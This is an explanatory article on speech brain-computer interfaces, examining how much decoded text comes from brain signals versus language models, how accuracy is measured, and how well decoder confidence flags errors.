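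Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones report in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that no earlier non-invasive system had beaten chance on the standard measures. Theirs did, with BLEU scores 1.4 to 2.6 times those of earlier work. Some of the gain came from combining larger sets of recordings. Some came from a large language model that rescored the candidate words, and from "in-filling", where a model predicts words outside the decoder's vocabulary. In-filled words may well be correct, but the model supplies them, and the evidence for them is the surrounding text.

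Controls have since become stricter. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) includes a baseline in which the language model works alone, under the same limits on vocabulary and sentence length as the full system. It also includes artificial noise that matches the average and variability of real MEG at each sensor and moment but contains no information about the word the person heard. Plain random numbers would be a weaker control because they look nothing like a brain recording. A model might fail on them just because the input is strange, and its developers might wrongly conclude that it had been using information from the brain.

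Many of the non-invasive tasks are also much easier than an implant's. *MEG2text* (2026) describes a benchmark in which volunteers listen to speech and the decoder, given the exact moment a word begins, ranks 50 candidates. T15's system has to detect when he is speaking and choose among 125,000 words. An implant user also has to produce the words rather than listen to them.

The strongest non-invasive result so far comes from Meta. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39%, and for the best participant half the sentences had at most one wrong word. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers added data. A system that ignored the brain would do far worse than this. Implants have done better, with error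 rates of about 25% in 2021 and 2023 and 2.5% for T15, though the researchers suggest that people had thought only implants could reach the accuracy they report.

The participants were typing with working hands, though, so the decoder may depend on signals that come with real movement. The result doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who is paralysed. The method also relies on fine-tuned language models to interpret whole sentences.

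*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which describes the previous version, reports that the language model sometimes corrected the typist's own typing errors. The output was then closer to what the person meant than to what their fingers did. Most people would welcome that, but the model overrode evidence of an actual movement because the result looked misspelled. The same step could change an unusual surname that the person had typed correctly.

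Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) were the most open about using pretrained models to make up for missing evidence. In *MindVoice*, they used 10 hours of EEG and 49 hours of MEG to reconstruct speech that volunteers had heard. They describe the problem as underdetermined, meaning that the brain recording alone is not enough to establish what the speech was. Sound features predicted directly from the brain data tended to "collapse toward averaged features" with little recognisable meaning. MindVoice therefore passes its estimates through a speech recogniser, a library of learned sound units and a voice generator, each of which replaces something vague with something more like speech. The researchers chose not to fine-tune the voice generator on the original audio because this brought the output closer to the original sound but made it less intelligible.

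That trade-off may be reasonable in research on hearing, but it would be dangerous in a communication aid, because the voice could sound just as clear when the evidence was weak as when it was strong.

The EEG finding that noise works as well as brain data does not apply to the implants described so far. The implant studies recovered words or phonemes far above chance without a language model, and live decoding cannot use teacher forcing because nobody has the correct sentence in advance. It is therefore a mistake to cite the EEG failures as evidence that T15's text is invented, or to cite T15's accuracy as evidence that a headset works.

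The noise test can also be used on implants, and there are two reasons to run it regularly. First, developers are moving towards decoders in which a large language model writes freely, as in the failed EEG systems. Second, a user's signal can get worse if electrodes fail or the disease affects the cortex. The language model then has more influence over the choice of words, and the sentences may remain fluent. A system that passed the test in its first month might therefore do much worse in its fourth year.

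### Speech with no text in between

Direct voice synthesis gives a different kind of evidence. If listeners can understand the synthesized speech, the information must have come largely from the brain signal, although how strongly this follows depends on the test.

The system in *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface in an individual* produced recognisable words in the user's own voice. It chose them from a closed set of only six, which takes very little information.

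*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes a system without that limit. It turned the activity at T15's 256 electrodes into a voice modelled on his own, quickly enough for him to hear himself as he spoke. He could change his intonation and sing short melodies, which a text decoder can't convey. According to UC Davis, listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke without the implant.

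*A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* reports a score of 100% on another, easier test of the same system, in which listeners heard a sentence and chose the matching transcript from six. With six options, a listener needs to catch only one or two distinctive words. When listeners had to write down what they heard, the word error rate was 43.75%. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* makes the same distinction across the whole field, saying that picking out a candidate and transcribing exactly are different achievements and need different tests, even if both end in text. The open transcription result is the one to use for judging how much the signal contains. It suggests that a stranger could understand over half of T15's words without the help of a language model.

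In November 2026 The Straits Times reported that the Davis researchers had raised word intelligibility to 94%, with a delay of 10 milliseconds, by reanalysing recordings, and that outside experts still wanted tests in real time. *Brain2voice 2.0*, a University of California page for potential licensees, appears to describe the same technology. It describes the speech as at least eight times more intelligible than with earlier approaches. Eight times the earlier 56% would exceed 100%, so the comparison is presumably between error rates. An eightfold cut from 43.75% would leave about 5.5%, which roughly fits the 6% implied by the newspaper's figure.

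If the 94% figure holds up in live use, then for users with signals as good as these, a text decoder's language model would mostly be making small corrections to words already present in the brain signals. So far the figure comes from an offline reanalysis, which cannot show how a user would respond to hearing the new voice's mistakes.

Results from T12's recordings are less encouraging. Chandra and colleagues used the same neural encoder in two kinds of system. The systems that produced text first, with the help of language models, had word error rates of 20.6% and 22.9% once a synthesiser had read the text aloud. The system that went straight to speech had a rate of 47.2%. Some of that gap of about 25 points reflects a shortage of training data rather than the language models' contribution. On sentences the systems had already met in training, the gap nearly vanished, with error rates of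 6.8% for direct speech and 5.9% for the text-based system without the large language model. The direct system could learn to turn T12's signals into words, but less than six hours of recordings was too little for it to do this reliably with new sentences.

### What the synthesisers have learned about English

All of these synthesisers have learned some patterns of English, such as which sounds tend to follow which, and the designs differ in how much they can use those patterns.

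Chandra and colleagues' system uses a synthesiser code in which the representation of each phoneme depends on its neighbours, so the system draws on knowledge from far more speech than T12 attempted. The researchers also measured word errors with Whisper, an automatic speech recogniser that strongly favours likely English word sequences. The 47.2% word error rate therefore reflects both the system, which has no text decoder, and Whisper, which has something very like one.

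Brain2voice 2.0 predicts phonemes and learned sound units at the same time as the sound. It uses only past and present data, so unlike T15's text system, it cannot revise a word it has already produced. But its network could use the first half of a word to anticipate the second half.

*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* describes the design that comes closest to having its own language model. It produced speech in 80-millisecond steps for the woman in the 2023 avatar study. The design is a recurrent neural network transducer, a type of model borrowed from speech recognition that predicts each new unit from the incoming signal and the units it has already produced. The part that tracks its earlier output behaves much like a small language model.

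Neuroscience News' *Brain-to-Voice AI Streams Natural Speech for People with Paralysis* describes how researchers tested whether the system had just memorised its training sentences. They used 26 words that were absent from the training data, the code words of the NATO alphabet such as "Alpha" and "Bravo". Success on such a test is good evidence that the network has learned to build words out of sounds, because a system that had only learned a list of words could not produce new ones. However, the test is easier than everyday speech because it has only 26 words, and they were chosen for radio use because they are hard to confuse.

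T15's synthesiser faced a harder test, because he used it to say made-up words and interjections. When a listener hears the nonsense word he was attempting, it is very hard to attribute that to anything except the brain signal. Error rates for nonsense words and random word lists would be the most informative addition to the 94% figure, because they would show how intelligible the speech is when neither the network nor the listener can guess the words.

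The listener's guesses are the last source of words that did not come from the user, and they must account for some of the 60% of words understood in the 2025 study. But listeners could also guess at T15's natural speech, and they understood only 4% of the words in it.

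## How often does the text match what the user meant to say?

The best evidence on ordinary conversation is the record of T15's daily use, which Card and colleagues published in June 2026. In about 22 months after his surgery, he used the system for 3,801 hours on 444 days and produced 183,060 sentences containing 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. About nine months in, a change to the trial's rules let him and his care partners run the system without a researcher in the house, and his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. He used it to talk to family, friends and clinicians, and he kept a full-time job.

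The UC Davis implant reached 99% accuracy in copy tasks. In daily use, the patient marked 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct when they first appeared. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) applies the copy-task figure to daily use when it describes "99% accurate speech over two years of independent daily use".

### What T15 reported about his own sentences

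After each utterance, T15 could fix the text, then chose one of four ratings: "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". The researchers told him to be strict, so text with "cats" in place of "cat" did not count as "correct". Their published totals use slightly different groups. The last two columns here are calculated from their percentages.

| Outcome | Share of sentences | Approximate number | Per day of use |
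|---|---|---|---|
| Correct straight away | 53.3% | 97,600 | 220 |
| Wrong at first, corrected by T15 | 12.9% | 23,600 | 53 |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 47,800 | 108 |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | 14,100 | 32 |

The totals have no line for "one word wrong", so the "mostly correct" group presumably includes those sentences unless he fixed them.

Card and colleagues report that 92% of sentences in daily use were at least mostly correct. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that this figure includes the sentences T15 corrected himself. His corrections probably make little difference to the 92%, because most of the sentences he corrected were already nearly right. He changed 12.7% of the words in them, or about 1.3 words in an average sentence of 10.5. The corrections matter more for the share of sentences that were exactly right, which they raised from 53% to 66%.

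About a third of the sentences, or roughly 140 per day of use, therefore kept at least one mistake. T15 knew about these because he marked them himself. Some never reached a listener, because he decided whether to have a sentence read aloud. The published figures don't show how often he repeated himself, explained the mistake or let it stand.

### From word accuracy to whole sentences

The copy-task figures are per word and the daily ratings are per sentence, so comparing them requires a conversion. If each word has the same chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent, a sentence of *n* words has probability *pⁿ* of being entirely right. T15's sentences averaged 10.7 words.

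| Setting | Word accuracy | Sentences entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Copy task, best result | 99.2% | about 92% (predicted) |
| Copy task, silent speech | 96.5% | about 68% (predicted) |
| Daily use | about 94% (implied) | 53.3% (T15's ratings) |

Much of the difference between 92% and 53% comes from how T15 was speaking. In the copy tasks with the best scores, he made sounds as he tried to talk, at about 31 words a minute. At home he gradually switched to moving his face without using his voice, because it took less effort. This nearly doubled his speed but changed the activity in his cortex, and the decoder made more mistakes. The 96.5% figure is therefore a fairer comparison with his daily use.

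The last three copy-task sessions also used a more accurate decoder that the researchers introduced on day 600, while the 53.3% is an average over all the months of home use, most of them with the older decoder. T15's ratings improved over time even though his sentences got longer, so the average probably understates how well the system worked by the end.

That still leaves a gap between 68% and 53%. Card and colleagues mention that T15 often ran several sentences together into one utterance. This makes a perfect score less likely, but it doesn't explain the gap, because the average of 10.7 words already includes the long utterances. (The longest that he marked as correct was 215 words.) A mixture of long and short utterances should be entirely right slightly more often than the average length suggests. At 96.5% accuracy, if half the utterances had three words and half had 18, 71% would be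 entirely right, compared with 69% if all of them had 10.5 words.

Clustered errors have the same effect, since several mistakes in one sentence make only that sentence wrong. Both simplifications overstate word accuracy in daily use, so the real figure was probably below 94%.

The ratings allow another rough estimate of the error rate. A "mostly correct" sentence had at least one wrong word and, by the threshold T15 said he used, no more than about a third. An "incorrect" sentence had more than a third. Adding the words he corrected gives an overall rate between 7% and 18%, if the badly decoded sentences were about as long as the rest. The 18% figure assumes that every word in every "incorrect" sentence was wrong, which is surely too harsh. A rate near 10% seems more likely, about three times the rate in the silent copy task.

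Several things could explain this. Card and colleagues found that speaking rate and fatigue both affected accuracy. T15 averaged 56 words a minute at home and just under 50 in the silent copy task. A copy session had 50 to 200 test sentences, depending partly on his energy, while at home he sometimes kept the system running for 19 hours. New features and software bugs also made accuracy fluctuate.

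The topic mattered too, as the scoring rule would suggest, because a person's own conversation is less predictable than prompted sentences. For the 2024 version of T15's system, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists a word error rate of 2.5% when he copied prompted sentences and 3.7% in conversation for which researchers had labels. Choosing his own words seems to have raised the error rate by about half, too small an increase to explain a threefold difference.

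Nobody has separated these causes. Researchers could try by asking T15 to copy sentences he had already produced and confirmed at home, some in the morning and some late in the evening. The words would then be typical of him, and the researchers would know what he was trying to say.

### How far to trust the ratings

T15 had good reason to rate his sentences carefully. He was the only person who knew what he had tried to say, and the researchers had told him they would use his ratings to improve the decoder. He reported pressing the wrong button on less than 1% of sentences. But Card and colleagues acknowledge they could not independently check what he had meant.

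The 1% covers slips with the buttons but not mistakes that T15 failed to notice, which nobody can count. It is easy to read "can" as "could" when the sentence says roughly what you expected. The 53.3% is therefore the share of sentences in which he noticed nothing wrong, and the share that matched his words exactly must be a little lower.

A "mostly correct" sentence can still contain a serious error. If he had said "I did not take the blue pills this morning" and the screen showed "I did take the blue pills this evening", one of the nine words would be missing and another would be wrong. The sentence would still be mostly correct by his threshold of about two thirds, but it would badly mislead a nurse.

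Some conversations are missing from the saved data. T15 could turn on a privacy mode that stopped the system from saving anything, and he may have used it for the kind of talk that language models predict poorly.

A reader also can't work out the ratings from the text. One utterance that T15 rated "mostly correct" begins "very decision because", which is not English. One that he rated "incorrect" begins "it is more of a concern for men in here", which is odd but grammatical. Two of the published sentences with a single wrong word are more worrying because they read so naturally:

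- "and the computer is taking that attention and turning it into words". He may have meant "intention", which would make this a mistake in a sentence about how the implant works.
- "it will require us to modify our classes to be ready in time". This is the end of a message asking for an answer "today". The wrong word might be "classes", or it might be "today", in which case the colleague who received it had the wrong deadline.

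These are guesses, and his colleagues would have been guessing too, if they had thought to wonder.

### When a wrong word changes the meaning

Word error rate counts every wrong, missing or added word as one error, so losing "not" raises the score as much as losing "the". Counting all errors equally makes the score objective and easy to calculate and compare between laboratories. It worked well enough for developers of speech recognition, who mainly wanted to know how much typing a transcript would save.

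Word error rate can give a better score to a sentence that reverses the user's meaning than to one that preserves it. Suppose a user means to say "I do not want it". If the screen shows "I don't want it", there is one substitution and one deletion, so the error rate is 40%. If the screen shows "I do want it", there is only one deletion and the rate is 20%.

Added words cause a different problem. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) separates the error rate from the share of intended words that came through:

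share of intended words recovered = 1 − word error rate + (inserted words ÷ words in the correct sentence)

The paper uses this to show that subtracting the error rate from 100% gives a cautious estimate of the share of words the system recovers, because an inserted word raises the error rate without removing anything the user said. This estimate is reasonable for measuring how much information gets through, but it is a poor guide to whether the text keeps the user's meaning. If "I want to stop the treatment" is decoded as "I never want to stop the treatment", the system has recovered all six intended words but reversed the meaning.

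Short answers also have very little effect on the error rate, even though "yes", "no" and "stop" are often the replies that matter most. Card and colleagues divide the total errors in a session by the total number of words, so that very short sentences don't distort the result. In a test with 1,000 words, a "no" decoded as "now" adds a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate.

Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that average rates can hide "severe semantic failures". A listener can often recover the original word if its replacement sounds similar but makes no sense, but has no reason to try if the replacement is plausible. They want researchers to report how far errors change the sound, the word and the meaning, and how much the language model contributed.

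Researchers also score how similar the decoded sentence is in meaning to the intended one, using software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* warns that such scores can miss a changed name or a negation. "I am in pain" and "I am not in pain" are about the same subject and share most of their words, so they can score as very similar. For now, finding the dangerous mistakes probably requires a person who reads both sentences, or a set of test sentences written so that one small word decides the meaning.

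Card and colleagues don't sort T15's errors by how much they changed the meaning, and there seems to be no published analysis of this kind for anyone's daily use. One could start from the 31,557 words T15 changed in the sentences he corrected, since each change records what the system wrote and what he wanted instead. Counting the names, numbers and negations among them would give a first estimate of how often the system makes a serious mistake. The transcripts are private, so only the team that holds them could do this count. The count would also miss mistakes that T15 never saw or chose not to fix.

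### Could accepted mistakes train the decoder?

The decoder retrains on sentences T15 has confirmed, so a mistake he lets through can affect how it decodes later sentences. The size of the effect depends on whether the same mistake keeps happening.

Isolated slips should do little harm, because one wrong label is a tiny part of the training data. A repeated mistake could do more. Suppose T15 often says "could", the language model turns it into "can", and he doesn't notice or doesn't mind. The decoder would then get many examples in which the brain activity for "could" is labelled with the sounds of "can". If it learned from them, it would start to favour "can" even without the language model, so a researcher who switched the language model off to check what the decoder produced from brain activity alone would find the same wrong word.

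During use, the software trains on about two thirds of the new sentences and keeps the rest for validation. It saves an updated decoder only if performance on the validation sentences improves. This safeguard can miss labeling errors because the labels in both sets come from the same ratings. If "can" has replaced "could" in both sets, a decoder that repeats the mistake will score better than one that doesn't.

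The copy-task sentences in the training data offer some protection here because they pair the sounds of "could" with the right label. Accuracy on prompted sentences also stayed high throughout, so the results show no sign of errors compounding. Improving ratings at home are weaker evidence, because a mistake that T15 accepts counts as a correct sentence. A better test would be a regular copy task of easily confused pairs, such as "can" and "could" or "now" and "not", to see whether the decoder gets worse at telling them apart.

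Other designs would be more exposed to this. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe methods that update the decoder with its own most confident outputs without asking the user, so a confident mistake goes straight into training. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* recommends that users confirm updates to limit this gradual build-up of errors. T15's system does ask the user for confirmation.

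Because the decoder trains on confirmed sentences, a badly decoded sentence that T15 leaves uncorrected never becomes a training example. The decoder therefore trains mostly on what it can already decode, and least on the unusual names and phrases it gets wrong.

Users adapt as well. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that people may change their timing or exaggerate whatever the decoder picks up best. T15 might also have learned, perhaps without realising it, to choose phrases that tend to come out right. His ratings would then improve without any change in the software. The text would match what he tried to say, though he might have put it differently if he could still speak.

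### What other users' results add

T15 is the only implant user with a published accuracy rate for a large amount of free conversation. The other results show how closely other people might match his scores on copy tasks.

The figures for T12 are older. Goldman (2023), in *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person's intended words to computer screen*, identifies her as Pat Bennett, a former human resources director who trained the system in about 25 four-hour sessions. Her error rate with a large vocabulary was 23.8%. If errors were independent, only about one in 20 sentences of 10.7 words would be entirely right. Her tests used only prompted sentences, so there is no error rate for her own words. She could still type with her fingers, though, and answered Goldman's questions by email.

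That second way of communicating would be useful for testing. According to *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, a September 2026 study, both stroke survivors in the San Francisco trial can type by moving their heads. Such a user could privately type a sentence of their own and then try to say it. This would give researchers an independent record of the user's own words, which neither a copy task nor ordinary free use provides. It would be slow, but a few hundred sentences would be enough to check whether the user's ratings were reliable.

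The best sign that other people could get results like T15's comes from a study of six people with ALS or stroke, included in the review by Khajehnejad and colleagues. Training one decoder on all six participants cut word errors by an average of 51.1% compared with separate decoders. When the researchers adapted such a decoder to a person it had not been trained on, the error rate was below 7% after fewer than 200 sentences from that person. These results presumably come from copy tasks, since measuring an error rate requires a known sentence. If accuracy drops from copying to daily life about as much as it did for T15, such a user would still get many faulty sentences at home.

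Paradromics quoted two replies from its first participant: "Okay, I have a lot to say" and a 20-word message to anyone considering the operation. The company says both were exactly right, but a system with a word accuracy of 94% would get 27 words in a row right about one time in five. Even if the company had picked the two replies at random, which companies don't usually do for announcements, they would be good evidence only that word accuracy was above roughly 90%.

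The Straits Times account of T21, the singer at Davis, is about her voice and gives no figure for how accurately the system decodes her sentences.

The least encouraging result comes from a participant who needs an implant more than most, a person with advanced ALS who was locked in, depended on a ventilator and had long been unable to articulate speech (Jude, Haro and colleagues, 2026, *Decoding intended speech with an intracortical brain-computer interface*). This person seems to be T17, whom *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes as having six electrode arrays and communicating only with the eye muscles. T12 and T15, by contrast, could still make sounds and move their mouths to some extent.

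The decoder picked out phonemes and words well above chance, so the cortex was still producing usable signals, but it was much less accurate on whole sentences. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports a live word error rate of 22% for T17 with a 50-word vocabulary, compared with 9.1% for T12 and almost zero for T15. With an open vocabulary, T17's error rate was 48% in the best live block and 39% when the researchers reprocessed the recordings afterwards. T17 had two more arrays than T15, so a shortage of electrodes probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Years without any speech movement may have weakened the signals or made them less consistent, or the disease may have damaged the cortex itself, but data from one participant can't distinguish between these explanations.

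Jude and colleagues conclude that decoding phonemes alone may be too inaccurate for someone in this position to rely on as their main way of communicating. They suggest practice with live feedback, and decoding larger units of language from the middle precentral gyrus, a neighbouring part of the motor cortex. Decoding larger units might well lower the error rate, but it could also change the kind of mistake the system makes. A decoder that works from sounds tends to confuse words that sound alike, and the result is often odd enough for a listener to query. With larger units, the system might instead produce a wrong word that fits the sentence, and the user could object only through eye movements.

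## Can the system tell when it is wrong?

A plausible wrong word does less harm if the system marks it as doubtful. The staged decoders already calculate probabilities as they build a sentence. In principle, they could use these to underline a weak word, ask the user to repeat it, or show nothing when the signal is poor. But people learn to ignore underlining if there is too much of it, questions slow down an already slow conversation, and showing nothing could be dangerous when the user is calling for help. Whether any of these options is worth using depends on how reliably the system gives low probabilities to the words it gets wrong.

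### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the words it gives 90% confidence are correct. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here are three invented systems, each of which decodes 100 words and gets 90 right:

| System | Stated confidence | Words right | Calibration error | Resolution |
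|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 words | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 99% on 80 words, 55% on 20 | 79 and 11 | 0.2 points | 0.031 |
| C | 99.9% on 80 words, 97% on 20 | 79 and 11 | 9.3 points | 0.031 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 90%. It would be 0.09 if confidence perfectly separated the right words from the wrong ones.

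System A is perfectly calibrated but useless for flagging mistakes, because it gives every word the same confidence. If system B underlines its 20 doubtful words, it catches nine of the ten mistakes, with 11 false alarms. System C is badly overconfident, but it sorts the words as well as B does, and a developer could compare its confidence with its results and relabel 97% as 55%. Relabelling would not help system A, because every word would still have the same confidence. A common way to relabel is temperature scaling, which divides the decoder's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025), which describes a decoder that can decline to answer, calls temperature scaling simple and effective.

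### Why decoders trained with CTC are overconfident

Huang, Narasimha and colleagues measured how well confidence tracks correctness in brain-to-text decoders, from the phoneme probabilities in each frame up to whole words. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that decoders trained with CTC are systematically overconfident and stay highly confident when they are wrong. The related *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* (2025) found that the confidence of current systems does not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. If so, adjusting the confidence percentages to match average accuracy will not be enough to identify the errors.

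The cause is the missing timings. Because CTC adds up the probabilities of all the matching paths, a network that spreads its probability over several possible times for a sound gets a lower total. Suppose an "n" lasts two frames. If the network gives "n" and the blank 50% each in both frames, three of the four possible paths reduce to "n", for a total of 75%. If it gives "n" 100% in one frame and the blank 100% in the other, the total is 100%. Training therefore pushes the network to place each sound at a specific moment with high confidence, even though nobody has labelled the correct moment.

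According to *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* (2025), decoders trained on T12's and T15's recordings predict each phoneme in a single frame of 40 or 80 milliseconds, with blanks around it. A typical phoneme lasts about 100 milliseconds at 120 words a minute, and these users spoke at 32 to 62, so their phonemes should have lasted longer. Once the network consistently places a phoneme in one frame, the training signal for the neighbouring frames drops to almost nothing, so it stops learning from the rest of the sound. Its high confidence therefore comes partly from having to place the phoneme in one frame, not only from evidence that the sound was "n" rather than "d".

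Overconfidence can make the text worse even if nobody sees a confidence score. Suppose a user attempts a word with "d" and the decoder wrongly ranks "n" first. If it gives "n" 50% and "d" 40%, a language model that favours the "d" word by 10 to 1 will correct the mistake. If it gives "n" 98% and "d" 0.5%, the odds against "d" are 196 to 1 and the same language model won't correct it, even though the phoneme error rate is the same in both cases.

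*Prototyping Co-Control* varied the decoder's probabilities while keeping its best sequence of phonemes the same. It compared overconfident probabilities with versions that expressed more uncertainty or gave more weight to alternatives, and found that better calibration could substantially improve the final result. These were "oracle" manipulations, meaning that they used the correct answer, so they show how much good confidence estimates would help but not how to get them. According to *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the result improved because better calibration and resolution led the search to produce more varied candidates and helped the language model rank the intended one first.

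To get such probabilities from a real decoder, Huang, Narasimha and colleagues split the training into two stages. The first works out when each sound occurred. The second trains the network to classify the sounds with cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving little probability to the correct label. Because the timing is already settled, the network no longer has to be overconfident to place a sound in time. Decoding accuracy did not fall, and the new probabilities were significantly more reliable and informative, an improvement that error rates alone might not show.

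CTC scores can also be misleading for whole sentences. In ordinary speech recognition, *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) found that for 15.7% of utterances, candidate transcripts with higher CTC scores tended to have more errors. The figure was 6.9% with CR-CTC, a version of CTC that also trains the network to make consistent predictions.

Warnings would be most useful for uncommon words. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC* reports that uncommon words have three times the error rate of common ones. Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems*, found that mistakes on uncommon words also do more damage to the meaning. A flag based on the combined score may work badly for these words, because the language model gives everyday words higher scores than surnames. The flag would tend to miss the mistake when the system replaces a surname with an everyday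 word, and to mark surnames that the system decoded correctly.

### How a prior can make a mistake look certain

In the "now" and "not" example, raising α from 1 to 2 increased the system's confidence in the wrong word from 80% to 99%, with no new evidence from the brain. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) studied this effect over tens of thousands of decisions.

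The study used MEG recordings of 27 people listening to English speech. For each three-second window of brain data, a decoder tried to pick the matching audio from a fixed list of 1,464 segments. It was right 44.4% of the time. The researchers then added a contextual prior, which used the preceding windows to estimate which sentence the person was hearing and raised the scores of that sentence's segments. As in the implants' scoring rule, α sets the prior's weight. With α at 2.7, accuracy rose to 58.8%. On average, the prior corrected 10,381 wrong answers and made only 51 right answers wrong.

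Zhang and Liu measured confidence as the margin between the two highest combined scores. They looked only at answers that were wrong before the prior was added, and tested whether the ones it repaired had larger margins than the ones that stayed wrong. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen repaired answer has a larger margin than a randomly chosen remaining error, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the repaired answers always have larger margins, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means the errors tend to have larger margins.

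The result depended on where the right answer had started in the ranking by neural score:

| Starting rank of the right answer | AUROC, combined margin | AUROC, prior's own margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4–5 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 6–10 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 11–20 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 21–50 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

The system's confidence was a useful guide when the right answer started near the top of the ranking, but misleading when it started far down. A developer could easily miss this because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well across the whole test, with an AUROC of 0.87. In 46.6% of the remaining errors, the right answer had started below 20th place.

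The explanation is in the addition. To win, a right answer that starts behind must first make up its deficit, which limits its final lead:

winning margin ≤ α × (range of prior scores) − starting deficit

If the right answer starts 5 points behind and the prior can add at most 6 more points to it than to its rival, it can win by at most 1 point. The winning margin of a remaining error isn't limited in this way, because the top two candidates can both be wrong. Suppose two wrong candidates have neural scores of 10.0 and 9.9, and the right one has 5.0. If the prior adds 3 to the first, nothing to the second and 4 to the right one, the scores become 13.0, 9.9 and 9.0. The right answer is still third, even though the prior added the most to its score, and the margin between the two wrong candidates has grown from 0.1 to 3.1.

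In one of Zhang and Liu's real examples, the right answer rose from 40th place to 7th while the margin grew from 0.07 to 3.54. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds between the top two candidates, so the system went from a near tie to odds of about 34 to 1 in favour of a wrong answer.

The figure of 0.39 is less serious than it sounds, because the prior repaired only about 1% of the errors in that group, so distrusting every answer there would nearly always be correct. But a system in use can't identify that group, because it has no record of where the right answer started. It has only the margin, and some of these errors have large margins.

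Zhang and Liu also tried a language model as the prior. When they gave it the true preceding words, accuracy improved most at an α of 0.5, by 11.2 points. At an α of 1, accuracy improved by only 9.2 points, but confidence better indicated which answers the prior had corrected. Tuning α for accuracy alone may therefore make the confidence estimates worse.

A live system doesn't have the true preceding words. When the language model received the decoder's own guesses instead, accuracy rose by only about 1.3 points at the chosen setting, and AUROC was below 0.5 in every group with enough repairs to measure.

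### Reading the neural and prior scores separately

Recalibration cannot fix this, because any relabelling that keeps the answers in order still ranks an answer with a larger margin above one with a smaller margin. Zhang and Liu went back to the separate scores and found that the gap between the prior's two highest-scoring sentences was a good guide at every starting rank, as the last column of the table shows. When that gap was in the largest fifth, the prior's top sentence was right 98% of the time, compared with 20% in the smallest fifth.

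The researchers then trained a small network on 15 measurements taken from the neural, prior and combined scores. For each window, the network either gave a shortlist of segments or abstained. When set so that 92% of its shortlists contained the right segment, it answered on 74.5% of windows. A network that used only the combined margin answered on 56.7% at the same reliability, and its shortlists were longer, averaging 6.3 segments instead of 5.2.

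A conversation usually needs one answer rather than five. When limited to a single segment, the full network answered on 58.3% of windows, and 90.5% of those answers were right. A method based on the margin alone answered on 48.7% of windows, and 89.1% of its answers were right.

The 92% is also an average, and the network did much worse when the neural evidence was poor, which is when a user would most want it to abstain. When the right answer started below 50th place, the network still gave a shortlist on 31% of windows, and about 93% of those shortlists omitted the right answer.

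### What carries over to implants

Zhang and Liu's participants were healthy people listening to recordings. The software chose from a fixed list and was given the start time of each word. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an implant would produce wrong output with high confidence. T15's decoder probably ranks the right sentence at or near the top far more often than the MEG decoder ranked the right segment there.

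The remedy may also work less well with a language model. The prior that gave such good warnings was built from earlier brain recordings. When the prior was a language model working from the decoder's own guesses, its margin had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.70.

However, the limit on winning margins applies to any system that adds a weighted prior to neural scores and calculates its confidence from the total. T15's system adds scores this way. The limit is most severe when the user tries to say a name that is missing from the system's dictionary, because even a large margin then compares two wrong sentences.

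Developers of staged decoders could save the neural and language-model scores separately and flag any word on which the two strongly disagree. This would catch the "now" and "not" mistake, because the neural evidence favoured "now" by 5 to 1. It would also flag many words that the language model had corrected properly, so developers would need to test it on real sentences. End-to-end decoders have no separate language-model score to compare. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate uncertainty as well as accuracy. That would at least show which designs have this problem.

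### Would it help to show the user?

No published speech implant appears to show its user a confidence level for each word. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) list 17 features they added to T15's system over about 18 months. The features include other candidate sentences and suggestions for replacing a word, but nothing that marks a word as doubtful, so T15 has to notice a mistake himself before he can use them to correct it.

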